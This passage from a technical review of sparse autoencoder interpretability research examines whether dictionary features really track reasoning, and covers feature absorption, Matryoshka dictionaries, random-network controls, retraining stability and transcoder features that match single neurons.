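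A search for counterexamples is also a hard test for a feature to pass. Gemini could write up to 50 texts of each kind for a feature, and the search ended after three successes of each kind. Even good features have gaps, as the Arabic feature in the one-layer model did with the prefix "al-". It would help to run the same procedure on a feature with strong independent support, such as the `_6 + _9` feature in Haiku. If that feature also failed, the score of zero out of 248 would be less informative about reasoning features in particular.

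The larger limitation is that the study considered only the 100 features that best separate reasoning from web text, out of 16,384 or more. This selects for features that are active in most reasoning texts, which favours style and subject matter. The `_6 + _9` feature carries out a step of a calculation, but it would probably not be selected because it fires only on certain sums and also fires in citations and tables. The selection also varied considerably with the texts used. A feature for reasoning in general should be selected with both maths solutions and general questions, but in the Gemma 3 models only 11 to 32 of the 100 features chosen with maths solutions were also chosen with general questions.

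Ma and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They say their results don't rule out features that respond partly to a cue and partly to reasoning, or reasoning spread over many features, none of which tracks it alone. The circles for days and months show that a group of features can represent a variable that no single feature represents alone. The experiments establish a narrower point, that a large difference in a feature's activation between reasoning and other text is poor evidence that the feature tracks reasoning, even if it doesn't depend on a few tokens.

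### Features for whole steps and passages

One response is to look for features of whole reasoning steps instead of single tokens, because reconsidering a plan takes a sentence or more and an ordinary autoencoder describes each token separately. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each step of a solution a single sparse list of features. A small language model processes the problem, the earlier steps and the new step, and compresses the result into the list. A second model receives the problem, the earlier steps and the list, and must reconstruct the new step. Because the second model already has the earlier steps, the list needs to contain only what the new step adds.

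The researchers then trained simple classifiers to predict properties of a step from its features. The table compares them with a baseline that uses no features and with the better of two methods based on token-level features. Lower scores are better for length and first token. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the classifier is choosing between.

| Property | No features | Token-level | Step-level, Qwen | Step-level, Llama |
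|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step is correct, GSM8K | 70.5% | 74.4% | 78.6% | 80.6% |
| Step is correct, MATH-500 | 70.7% | 86.9% | 82.7% | 86.2% |
| Step is logical, MATH-500 | 55.1% | 67.4% | 76.6% | 71.9% |
| Length of step, GSM8K (error) | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| First token, GSM8K (perplexity) | 61.0 | 61.6 | 4.1 | 2.7 |

Step-level features improve most over token-level features, by far, at predicting a step's length and first token, which are surface properties. The training should produce this result, since the second model needs information about how a step begins and where it ends to reproduce it. For predicting correctness, the gain is modest on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and absent on the harder MATH-500. Describing a whole step at once therefore isn't enough by itself to make a dictionary's features capture reasoning instead of wording.

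Yang and colleagues also conclude that language models partly know whether a step is correct before they write it. The experiment can't show this, because the first model has read the finished step by the time it produces the features. Much of the training text also came from other sources, including GPT-4 and the writers of olympiad solutions. The features describe steps in a text and may have little to do with how any model arrived at those steps.

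Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, stay closer to the ordinary method. They take the activations of Qwen3.5-9B-Base at layer 21, average them over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens, and train an autoencoder on the averages. Averaging should weaken isolated cues. If "wait" occurs once in 128 tokens, its direct contribution shrinks by a factor of 128, while anything present throughout the passage keeps its full strength. In the terms of the theorem, a becomes smaller. (A second version has to predict the average of a neighbouring passage from the same document, which favours whatever the two have in common.)

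Their test of reasoning is based on the second and third criteria. They chose one feature for each of five relations, including planning, induction and backtracking, which means revising an earlier choice after an obstacle or new information. Another language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, wrote 500 passages for each relation. The researchers used 400 to choose the feature and 100 to test it. DeepSeek then rewrote each test passage in two ways. The first version expressed the relation without its telltale words, and the second used some of those words without the relation. For example, "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" expresses backtracking without the word "wait".

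When the telltale words were removed, the feature from the averaged activations still detected 66% of the backtracking passages, while features from two token-level autoencoders detected fewer than 5%. The feature from the averaged activations also rejected passages that had the words but not the relation. Since all the passages share DeepSeek's prose, the feature wasn't just responding to that.

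The comparison favours the new method, however. The words that DeepSeek had to remove from the first set and keep in the second included those that most strongly activated the two token-level features, but the researchers made no such list for the averaged features. If the averaged features depend on other cues, such as words for obstacles and delays, the rewritten passages may have kept them. Wang and colleagues defend the design by arguing that someone searching for examples of backtracking will also want those without the usual words. That justifies the design as a test of search, but a fair comparison of what the features represent would target each method's own cues.

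The results also depend on the scoring rule. When the researchers pooled one token-level method's activations over 128-token passages and set new thresholds, its rejection rate for misleading backtracking passages rose by 24 percentage points, but its detection rate for the original passages fell by 31 points. Even the best feature misses a third of the cue-free passages, so it would not meet the strict criteria of Ma and colleagues. It is still the best evidence so far that a single feature can track a reasoning relation when the wording changes. Wang and colleagues define planning as organizing actions towards a goal, so the text about packing china would count as a correct detection under their definition.

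*Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) instead searches for reasoning directions without supervision. This removes the need for a list of words, but someone still has to name the directions afterwards, and those names need the same tests.

### Finished solutions and good reasoning

Researchers can also compare good reasoning with bad, rather than comparing reasoning with other text. Both groups then contain the same kind of writing, which should remove many surface differences. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) tried this with solutions that a model had written during reinforcement learning, where each attempt receives a numerical reward. They trained an autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B's activations for 1,000 attempts with high rewards and 1,000 with low ones.

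The silhouette score measures how cleanly two groups separate, with a maximum of 1 and values near 0 for groups that overlap. The features that best distinguished good attempts from bad scored 0.79. This is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers picked those features for separating the groups and then measured the separation on the same texts. All 16,384 features together scored 0.005. A public autoencoder for the same model, trained on ordinary text, had no feature that met the researchers' threshold for telling the groups apart.

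The high-reward attempts were also more often finished. Of these, 99% put the final answer in a box, as the problems required, compared with 69% of the low-reward attempts. All the high-reward attempts closed the reasoning section, compared with 83% of the low-reward ones. Their median length was 1,211 words, compared with 453. Nagilla and colleagues call this the solution-completeness confound. A feature that seems to detect sound reasoning may only detect that the solution was finished.

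To see how much of the difference such cues explain, they trained classifiers that never saw the model's activations. One used only an attempt's length and whether it had a closed section and a boxed answer. It ranked a random good attempt above a random bad one 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Another used the words of the text and reached 83%, or 75% on attempts it had not seen in training. Removing the phrases that mark an answer hardly changed the second classifier's results. Completeness is therefore only part of the confound, and the two groups also differ in other ways, perhaps in the topic or difficulty of the problems. The study removes the reason for thinking that the autoencoder's features needed to detect anything deeper, though it doesn't show that they rely on the same cues.

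*Thinking vs. NoThinking* (August 2026) is especially exposed to this problem. It compares two modes of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. In one, the model writes out its reasoning, and in the other, the researchers force it to leave the reasoning section empty. This is a better contrast than maths against web text because the model and the problems are the same. But the researchers trained a separate dictionary for each mode, with different settings and amounts of text, so the differences they report, such as fewer but stronger activations when the model reasons, could come partly from the dictionaries.

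They chose features by total activation, which favours features that are active nearly everywhere over those that mark a particular step. They then suppressed the three most active ones while the model was reasoning:

| Feature suppressed | Words such as "wait" and "maybe", per 1,000 tokens | Solutions that still had a boxed answer | Length of output | Variety of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28634 | +34.2 | 0% | +454% | −63% |
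| 4416 | −19.4 | 10% | +410% | −37% |
| 8893 | −4.3 | 0% | +107% | −42% |

The paper concludes that reasoning and formatting depend on the same features, and that the model compensates for the loss of feature 28634 by writing more phrases of self-reflection. A simpler explanation that fits the same numbers is that the model began to repeat itself and never reached the end, where the boxed answer belongs. The count of words such as "wait" would then rise if the loop contained them and fall if it didn't. The paper's measures cover only surface properties of the text. They don't show whether the answers were correct, or whether suppressing other equally active features would have had the same effect.

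Unfinished attempts could also have influenced some of the steering results of Galichin and colleagues. If some attempts without steering hit the length limit before reaching an answer, a feature that shortens the chain of thought, as feature 61104 does, could raise the score without improving the reasoning. Comparing accuracy only among finished attempts would show whether this happened.

The step-level classifiers avoid the simplest form of the confound because they judge one step at a time. But a closing line such as "so the answer is 18" is easy to recognize, and final steps may be correct more or less often than earlier ones. A classifier given only a step's length and position would show how much of the accuracy comes from this. The backtracking test of Wang and colleagues avoids the confound more fully because its passages are complete paragraphs and the rewritten versions are of similar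 length. However, Qwen only reads these passages, so a feature could recognize a story in which travellers turn back at a blocked road and still play no part when the model abandons its own approach to a problem.

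## How the sparsity penalty breaks a rule into exceptions

When a reasoning feature switched off after Gemini paraphrased the reasoning, Ma and colleagues counted that against the feature. But a feature can also be inactive because a more specific feature already carries its information, as "horse" did for "animal" in the invented example of feature absorption. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect in *A is for Absorption* and demonstrated it in real sparse autoencoders, using the task of naming a word's first letter, which follows an exact rule.

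### The word "short"

The researchers gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that list a few words with their first letters and end with a new word, as in "dog has the first letter:". They trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at the new word, which gave them an independent measure of whether the model represents that letter. Then they searched Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for this model, for the feature closest to each probe.

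In one dictionary for layer 3, feature 6510 seems to mean "starts with S". It detects such words with an F1 score of 0.81, but it does not fire on "short", although the model can spell the word and the S probe detects its first letter. Feature 1085, which responds to variants such as "short" and "SHORT", fires instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds about as much of the S direction to the residual stream as feature 6510 would.

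To test whether the model uses this, the team ablated the active features one at a time and measured the logit of "S" minus the average logit of the other letters. Ablating feature 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, while ablating any other feature had an effect well below 0.5. When the team first removed the S direction from feature 1085, ablating the feature no longer had a significant effect. So on this word, the model gets the first letter from a feature whose natural label is "short".

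### Why training rewards absorption

Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "short" as two directions at right angles, s and h, each with length one. On most S words the activation is s, and on "short" it is s + h. Two dictionaries can reconstruct both cases exactly:

| | Separate features | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the S feature | s | s |
| Direction of the "short" feature | h | (s + h)/√2 |
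| Activations on another S word | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Activations on "short" | 1 and 1 | 0 and √2 |
| L1 penalty on "short", divided by λ | 2 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries have zero reconstruction error, so the second has the lower loss however small λ is. The encoder can switch the S feature off on "short" by using s − h as that feature's row, since its dot product is 1 with s and 0 with s + h.

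Merging "short" with its first letter lowers the sparsity penalty in the same way as merging "the" with "physics", but it doesn't add a feature to the dictionary. A dictionary that merges "the" with "physics" still needs a feature for each word alone. The word "short" always starts with "s", so the merged feature can replace the one for "short".

Chanin and colleagues prove that training can reach this solution gradually. They give the S feature the encoder row s − δh and the "short" feature the direction h + δs. They show that as δ rises from 0 to 1, the penalty falls steadily while the reconstruction stays perfect. In their proof, directions can grow longer, so the total activation on "short" falls from 2 to 1. If every direction must have length one, the total is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which also falls throughout, from 2 to 1.41.

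They also trained small autoencoders on artificial data with four directions. When the four occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all of them. When one direction occurred only together with another, the feature for the more general one stopped firing whenever both were present. If the strength of the general direction varied a little, its feature stayed on but dropped from 1.00 to as little as 0.12 before switching off. They call this partial absorption. Some absorption remained even when the specific direction appeared without the general one 5% of the time.

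The researchers found absorption in TopK-style autoencoders too, where representing "short" with one feature instead of two frees a place for something else.

### Measuring the absorption rate

For each letter, Chanin and colleagues first find the features that together detect it, adding another feature as long as it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. This allows for harmless splits, such as one dictionary's separate features for words with a lowercase "l" and an uppercase "L", which resemble the split of the base64 feature. They then take the words that the probe classifies correctly but that activate none of these features, and estimate the effect of ablating each feature that is active. A word counts as a case of absorption if the largest effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0 and the feature responsible has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe. The absorption rate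 is the number of such words divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

They consider this an underestimate because it misses partial absorption and cases where several features share the letter's direction. The measure also can't be used after layer 17 of Gemma, because by then attention has moved the information about the letter to the end of the prompt, so ablating features on the word has little effect. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and others for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Larger and sparser dictionaries had more absorption.

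*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports a high rate, 0.49, for a standard dictionary of 65,536 features trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 features active per token. The paper also shows how the gaps appear as a dictionary grows. In a small model trained on children's stories, a dictionary of 300 features had a feature for female words, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000 features, the matching feature no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", which had their own features.

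### New features and recombined ones

Larger dictionaries also contain concepts that smaller ones lack. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these from variants of what the smaller dictionary already had by moving features between dictionaries of different sizes, a method called stitching. If adding a feature from the larger dictionary to the smaller one improves the reconstruction, the feature brings new information. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller dictionary already represented that information and the added feature duplicates it.

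Testing every combination of features would take too long, so the researchers sorted them by cosine similarity to the features in the smaller dictionary. In GPT-2, adding a feature to the smaller dictionary tended to reduce the error if its similarity to every feature already there was below 0.7. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 features in one dictionary were new compared with a dictionary of 768, and adding them all reduced the squared error by almost 10%. One of the new features fires on "make sure" and has no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary. The other 879 features mostly represent information that the smaller dictionary already had, but with fewer features active at a time. The split depends on the threshold, which the researchers chose by inspection and set at 0.4 for Gemma.

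Some of the recombined features resembled several features of the smaller dictionary at once. Leask and colleagues illustrate why with three colours and three shapes. Six features, one for each colour and shape, can describe every coloured shape with two active at a time. Nine features, one for each combination such as "blue square", need only one active, so the sparsity penalty favours the nine if the dictionary has room for them.

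The team trained a second autoencoder on the first one's 49,152 feature directions to break such features into parts. The second autoencoder described each direction using about 4 of its own 2,304 features, and accounted for 55% of the variation among the directions. The table shows the results for three features.

| Feature | Parts |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity, words starting with E |
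| Rugby | sports, sports leagues, Ireland, words starting with R |
| Android | mobile phones, operating systems, Californian cities |

The Einstein and rugby features both contain a first letter, as we would expect from absorption. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

The parts may not be the model's own units. The second autoencoder leaves 45% of the variation unexplained, and it is also trained to produce sparse descriptions, so its features may themselves be compounds. However, they do resemble those of a similarly small dictionary trained directly on GPT-2's activations. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and recommend choosing the size that suits the task.

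### What a silent feature says about a rule

Gemma's apparent exception for "short" exists only in the dictionary, like the exception for horses in the invented example. The one-layer model's Arabic feature may have missed the prefix "al-" for the same reason. Some of the reasoning features that stopped activating when the text was paraphrased could also have been absorbed, although Ma and colleagues had other evidence against many of them.

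A feature's failure to activate is therefore not enough to show that the model itself breaks a rule. Researchers can also measure how much every active feature contributes along the rule's direction, if they have labelled examples to find that direction from. They can also check whether a feature's encoder row has a negative component that its decoder direction lacks, like the −h in the example. This is only a hint, because encoder rows also differ from decoder directions for other reasons, such as reducing crosstalk.

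Absorption can also make an intervention fail. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the first letter that Gemma gave for a word by zeroing the feature for the real letter and activating the feature for another. Gemma's answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others, as we would expect if the features for certain words still encoded the original letter. The edits worked better when the autoencoder had 16,000 features than when it had 65,000.

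In an attribution graph, an absorbed feature could hide an intermediate step. If the direction of a "Dallas" feature already included "Texas", the graph could show a direct link from Dallas to Austin even though the model had used the state. Absorption might partly explain the direct link in Haiku's graph.

Conversely, a feature for a combination, such as "blue square", is only weak evidence that the model treats the combination as a unit, because the sparsity penalty favours such a feature whether or not the model does. The evidence is stronger for the `_6 + _9` feature, because some models need such a combination to get from two digits to the last digit of their sum.

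Learning combinations isn't always an error, however. In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024), each artificial data point combined one element from each of two pairs, and the autoencoders mostly learned the combinations. Commenters objected that nothing in the data singled out the original elements. In the first dataset, the two elements always had equal strength, and the researchers agreed that the combinations were the better description there. Whether combinations are the better description of a language model depends on whether the model uses the parts separately. Researchers could test this by changing the colour in "blue square" and checking whether the model still treats the object as a square.

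### Nested dictionaries

A smaller dictionary has less absorption but misses more concepts, and allowing more active features also reduces absorption but makes the dictionary harder to read. Matryoshka autoencoders, which did well on the artificial data of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, change the training objective instead. Bussmann and colleagues trained one with 65,536 features in which the first 2,048 had to reconstruct the activation on their own, as did the first 6,144, and so on through five sizes. The loss adds up the errors of all five reconstructions.

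Suppose the S feature is among the first 2,048 and the "short" feature comes later. The first reconstruction of s + h then has a squared error of 2 if the S feature is silent and 1 if it fires with strength 1. Leaving it off now has a cost, even though the full dictionary could do without it. With an average of 40 active features, the results were:

| | Standard (BatchTopK) | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
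| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variation in activations explained | 72% | 70% |
| Training time | 1 | about 1.5 |

The large drop in absorption is worth the slightly worse reconstruction. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs, using a revised absorption score that includes partial absorption and works at every layer. As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, absorption got worse in every design, but only slightly in Matryoshka. Matryoshka's overall advantage was clearest with 40 to 200 active features and often disappeared above 200. The absorption score covers only first letters, so a good result doesn't guarantee that a feature for plural nouns or US states has no gaps.

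Nesting also makes another fault worse. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that a dictionary with too few features mixes correlated concepts, because this reduces reconstruction error. In the simplest case, one feature had to cover a general direction and a specific one that accompanied it a fifth of the time. The learned feature contained about a quarter as much of the specific direction as of the general one. This mixing caused a small error whenever the general direction appeared alone, but it lowered the average error. A stronger sparsity penalty didn't help, because the mixture didn't make the feature fire more often.

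One test for hedging in Gemma and Llama adds 64 features to a trained dictionary, continues training, and measures how far the old directions shift along the new ones. Every dictionary tested showed some hedging, even with 65,536 features, and it was much worse with 4,096 or fewer. The first level of a Matryoshka dictionary is about that small, so a feature there for words starting with S may fire on "short" as it should, but its direction may also include a little of several common S words. Giving the levels different weights in the loss improved the balance between hedging and absorption but eliminated neither.

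### Later attempts

In *Tree SAE* (2026), Cao, Nhat and colleagues build the hierarchy into the dictionary, so that a specific feature can fire only if its assigned general feature does. In GPT-2, their autoencoder matched Matryoshka on absorption and gave better reconstructions, but many of its features never fired. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports that earlier work found that matching pursuit, which selects features one after another, captures hierarchies in artificial data that ordinary autoencoders miss. When Cao, Nhat and colleagues tested it in GPT-2, however, it had more absorption than TopK.

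Cao and colleagues also warn against inferring a hierarchy from which features fire together. A feature for words about time, such as "today" and "morning", was weakly active whenever a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat" fired. The usual test would thus classify political parties as a special case of time. Comparing the features' directions with a probe showed that this was wrong.

*C²R* (2026) attributes both splitting and absorption to a loss computed on each activation separately, so nothing requires a general feature to respond consistently across examples. Adding a penalty for inconsistency reduced both problems, and reconstruction was no worse than with the best existing methods.

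*HiPACE* (2026) calculates when a dictionary will switch from one way of representing a hierarchy to another. It uses "absorption" for a different outcome, in which a general feature such as "fruit" replaces the specific ones for apples, bananas and pears. If k specific concepts are present, each adding detail of size α to the general direction, the switch happens at

λ = α²k / (k − 1)

With two concepts and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5. Above it, a single general feature gives a lower total loss but omits the detail, much as in Ma and colleagues' theorem about reasoning. A dictionary can therefore leave gaps in the general rule or lose the specific cases, depending on how strong the penalty is and how the concepts occur together.

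## Checking features against random networks, retraining and neurons

A sparse autoencoder produces a dictionary of features from any activations, and people can usually name many of those features. To test how much of a dictionary comes from the model, researchers have compared it with dictionaries from untrained networks, a second dictionary trained from a different random initialization, and the model's own neurons.

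### Networks with random weights

If features reflect what a model has learned, scrambling its weights should make them disappear. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer model and trained a new dictionary on the result. Most of the features they could interpret fired on a single token, such as a particular word, and they could make little sense of the rest. They concluded that training had given the original model a richer structure than the text alone would produce.

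Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the test on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They made three random versions of each model. The first had the weights from before training. In the second, noise with the same mean and variance replaced all the trained weights. In the third, it replaced all except those in the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. They also ran the trained model on meaningless input, in which each occurrence of a token got a new random vector, even if the token had appeared before.

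The language model Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features from each dictionary. It then used each description to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activate the feature. The table summarizes the results for the largest model, along with a measure called token entropy.

| Network | Does a token always start as the same vector? | Accuracy of descriptions | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
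| Trained | yes | well above chance | rises in later layers |
| Random weights | yes | similar to trained | lower, with no such rise |
| Trained, with new noise for every token | no | near chance | high throughout |

A sparse autoencoder can find features in a random network because the network is still a fixed function. If "cat" always enters as the same vector, a similar vector comes out each time, and the autoencoder can assign it a feature. In the simplest case, the input is x = Dz, where z is a short list of active concepts and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives (WD)z, which is the same short list with new directions. Real networks also have nonlinear steps, but in small simulations by Heap and colleagues, random MLPs preserved this sparse structure and sometimes seemed to add to it. They leave open whether preserving or adding sparse structure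 matters more in a language model.

If a feature fires only on the word "cat", the description "fires on the word 'cat'" is correct and earns a high score. Automated scoring therefore favors single-token features like those Bricken and colleagues found in their shuffled model. Their automated scores still separated the trained model from the shuffled one. Heap and colleagues also found a gap between trained and random models for the smallest Pythia models, but it narrowed as the models grew.

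Dictionary size may be part of the reason. The main one-layer dictionary had 4,096 features, far fewer than the number of tokens in a typical vocabulary, so many features of a random network would have to group unrelated tokens. Heap and colleagues used 64 features per dimension, which gives the largest Pythia model about 262,000 features. Its vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so every token could have several features. But dictionary size can't be the whole explanation, because their results for the 160-million-parameter model held up when they varied it by a factor of eight.

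Token entropy does separate the trained models from the random ones. Let p_t be the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token t in its strongest examples. The entropy is

H = −Σ p_t ln p_t

A feature that fires only on "cat" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.1. In the trained models, later layers had more features that respond to a variety of tokens, as expected if those layers represent more abstract things. But features in the noise condition also had high entropy, even though they were meaningless. High entropy therefore suggests that a feature is abstract only if the feature's description is also accurate.

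A good automated score shows that a description predicts where a feature fires, which is the weakest of the three readings of "this feature is X". It doesn't show that the model learned the feature, let alone that it uses it. Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. They tested only one family of models, and they compared averages over samples of 100 features, which could hide a minority of much more interesting features.

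Random networks are a more informative control when a feature's label refers to something the model has to compute. In Karvonen and colleagues' board-game experiments, dictionaries from random networks did far worse than those from trained ones. One reason is that the piece on a given square depends on a series of moves, so a feature for a single token can't reveal it. Another, suggested by Heap and colleagues, is that rare words tend to match distinct concepts, while useful concepts in chess need not be rare. The same control would suit addition, because a random network could easily have a feature for the token "36" but could hardly have one that fires on every sum ending in 5.

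### Training the dictionary twice

If a model had one true list of features and autoencoders could find it, two autoencoders trained on the same model should learn the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features on an MLP in Pythia 160M. They used the same text in the same order for both and varied only the random starting weights. The one-layer study, in contrast, compared autoencoders trained on different models.

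The features in a dictionary have no fixed order, so the researchers first had to match them across the two dictionaries. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs every feature in one dictionary with exactly one in the other so that the average cosine similarity is as high as possible. They ran it once on the encoder rows and once on the decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same match both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this standard, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their features. Dictionaries of 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

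Many of the unshared features look reasonable. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1. Its partner in the other dictionary responds to characters inside longer words, often in foreign languages, and the two directions have a similarity of 0.10. Shared features had better descriptions on average, but someone looking only at the first dictionary would have had no reason to doubt the court citation feature.

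When Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries, about 35% of the features in each had no match in any of the other eight. A harmless explanation is that the model may represent more concepts than a dictionary can hold, so each run picks a different sample. But 35% is far more than we would expect if each run drew its features at random from a long list of equally good candidates. If any two runs shared 42% of their features, the chance that a feature was missing from all eight other runs would be 0.58⁸, or about 1%. Some features therefore recur reliably, while many appear in only one run. The unshared features could still be real but rare concepts, since the features that fired least often tended to be unshared, but some unshared features fired often.

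The overlap was smaller for larger dictionaries and increased with longer training, and autoencoders with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK ones. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries with an L1 penalty, had found that more than 90% of features were shared. Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause of the mismatch, because allowing fewer active features makes absorption worse but increased the overlap between their dictionaries. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

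A feature that recurs across training runs can still be spurious. Absorption lowers the loss whatever the starting weights are, so two runs can both learn a feature for words starting with S that doesn't activate on "short". The single-token features of a random network would probably recur too.

In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) try to make dictionaries more stable by constraining training. Let e be a feature's encoder row and d its decoder direction. If the activation is 5d, the encoder returns 5(e · d), ignoring offsets, so the feature gets the right value only if e · d = 1. In ordinary dictionaries, e · d is close to 1 for many features but near 0 for a separate group. Features with a higher e · d are more likely to appear in another dictionary (a correlation of 0.65) and tend to have better automated descriptions (0.32).

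Aligned training makes the value 1 for every feature. The training adjusts a free vector a, and the encoder row is

e = a + (1 − a · d) d / ‖d‖²

For the bracket feature in the invented example, d is (−0.6, 0.8). If a is (0, 0.5), then a · d is 0.4, so the formula adds 0.6d and gives e = (−0.36, 0.98), which makes e · d exactly 1. The encoder row can still differ from the decoder direction. An older idea was to force the two to be identical, but that made reconstructions worse.

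In Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, aligned training improved reconstruction and nearly eliminated features that never fire, which make up about 20% of ordinary L1 dictionaries of 4,096 features. Separately trained dictionaries also became more similar. Brzozowski and Chung measured this by finding each feature's nearest neighbour in the other dictionary and averaging the similarities. Several features can have the same neighbour, so this measure is more lenient than one-to-one matching. The improvement therefore can't be compared directly with Paulo and Belrose's 42%.

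More stable features also aren't necessarily more accurate. The dictionary that absorbs "short" meets the new condition perfectly, so aligned training permits the same false exception as before. The feature for words starting with S has the encoder row s − h and the direction s, and the "short" feature can have the row √2 h and the direction (s + h)/√2. In both cases, the product of the row and the direction is 1.

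Two runs can also agree for trivial reasons, most obviously because they started from the same weights. Paulo and Belrose report that Google DeepMind used one random seed for the entire Gemma Scope collection, and they suspect that this partly explains why one study could match features across Gemma's layers. Brzozowski and Chung similarly attribute the stability of archetypal autoencoders to a shared starting point.

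### Features that copy a neuron

Comparing features with neurons is a different kind of check, because neurons are part of the model and don't depend on dictionary training. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that their transcoder features for addition mostly matched single neurons, and they found the same pattern well beyond arithmetic. They call a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if its encoder row and decoder direction both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 (depending on the transcoder) with those of the same neuron.

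Each neuron in these models' gated MLPs has two input directions. For an input of a given length, the neuron's activation is largest when the input points roughly halfway between them. The researchers therefore use the sum of the two directions as the neuron's encoder row when its activation is positive, and the difference when it is negative. Each neuron counts as two possible features, one for each sign.

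In 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, neuron features were rare in early layers but typically accounted for about half or more of all feature activations in late ones. In the Gemma 3 family, their share of late-layer activations rose from 58% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 83% in the 27-billion-parameter model. They made up only 6% and 37% of the dictionary in those two models, but each fired more than ten times as often as other features on average. In attribution graphs, they made up at least 40% of the nodes in the last third of the layers for every transcoder but one.

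The team then repeated the retraining test by training pairs of TopK transcoders of different sizes on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. They counted the features that recurred, matched a neuron, or did both.

| Features in dictionary | Recur in second run | Match a neuron | Both | Share of activations from recurring features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 | 30% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 10,200 | 9,600 | 25% |
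| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 | 22% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 | 20% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 | 14% |

Almost every neuron feature recurs, but most other features don't. Making the dictionary about 30 times larger only doubled the number of recurring features, to 22,000. That is about the number of neurons in the layer, which is 20,480 if we count each sign separately.

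However, the table doesn't support the stronger claim that neuron features are the only stable ones. In the smallest dictionary, 78% of the recurring features match a neuron, but in the largest only 48% do, which leaves 11,500 features that both runs found and that match no single neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski also mention that JumpReLU transcoders have many such features, which they did not study. In these TopK dictionaries, neuron features account for only 13–25% of activations, so their share depends a good deal on how the transcoder was trained.

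The researchers also tested whether transcoders respond to changes in the input as the real layer does. A layer's Jacobian is a table of how much each output entry changes when each input entry changes slightly. In a transcoder, every active feature contributes to this table through its encoder row and decoder direction. The Jacobian of the public transcoder at layer 22 had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with that of the real layer. Neuron features alone also reached about 0.3, while all the other features together reached about 0.05.

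This casts doubt on reading a transcoder's features as the steps of a computation, but it isn't conclusive, because the Jacobian describes only the effects of very small changes. A transcoder learns to reproduce a layer's output, and it could get the effect of a large change right, such as replacing one word with another, while getting the Jacobian wrong. Changing the features and observing the model would be a more direct test. The addition ablations left open whether features that match no neuron contribute to the computation.

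Some features seem to have learned fairly little. In a TopK transcoder, the encoder rows of features that matched a neuron ended up almost unrelated to their random starting values, but the rows of the other features still had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with theirs. In a JumpReLU transcoder, the encoder rows of most features that fired at all had moved far from their starting values, whether or not the features matched a neuron.

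Starting the encoder rows at neuron directions instead of random ones raised the share that ended up fairly close to a neuron (a similarity above 0.5) from 11% to 92%. Training also reached the same loss faster. So two very different dictionaries can reach the same loss on the same layer, and we can't use the loss to determine which is closer to what the model does. A high share of neuron features can also partly reflect the starting point.

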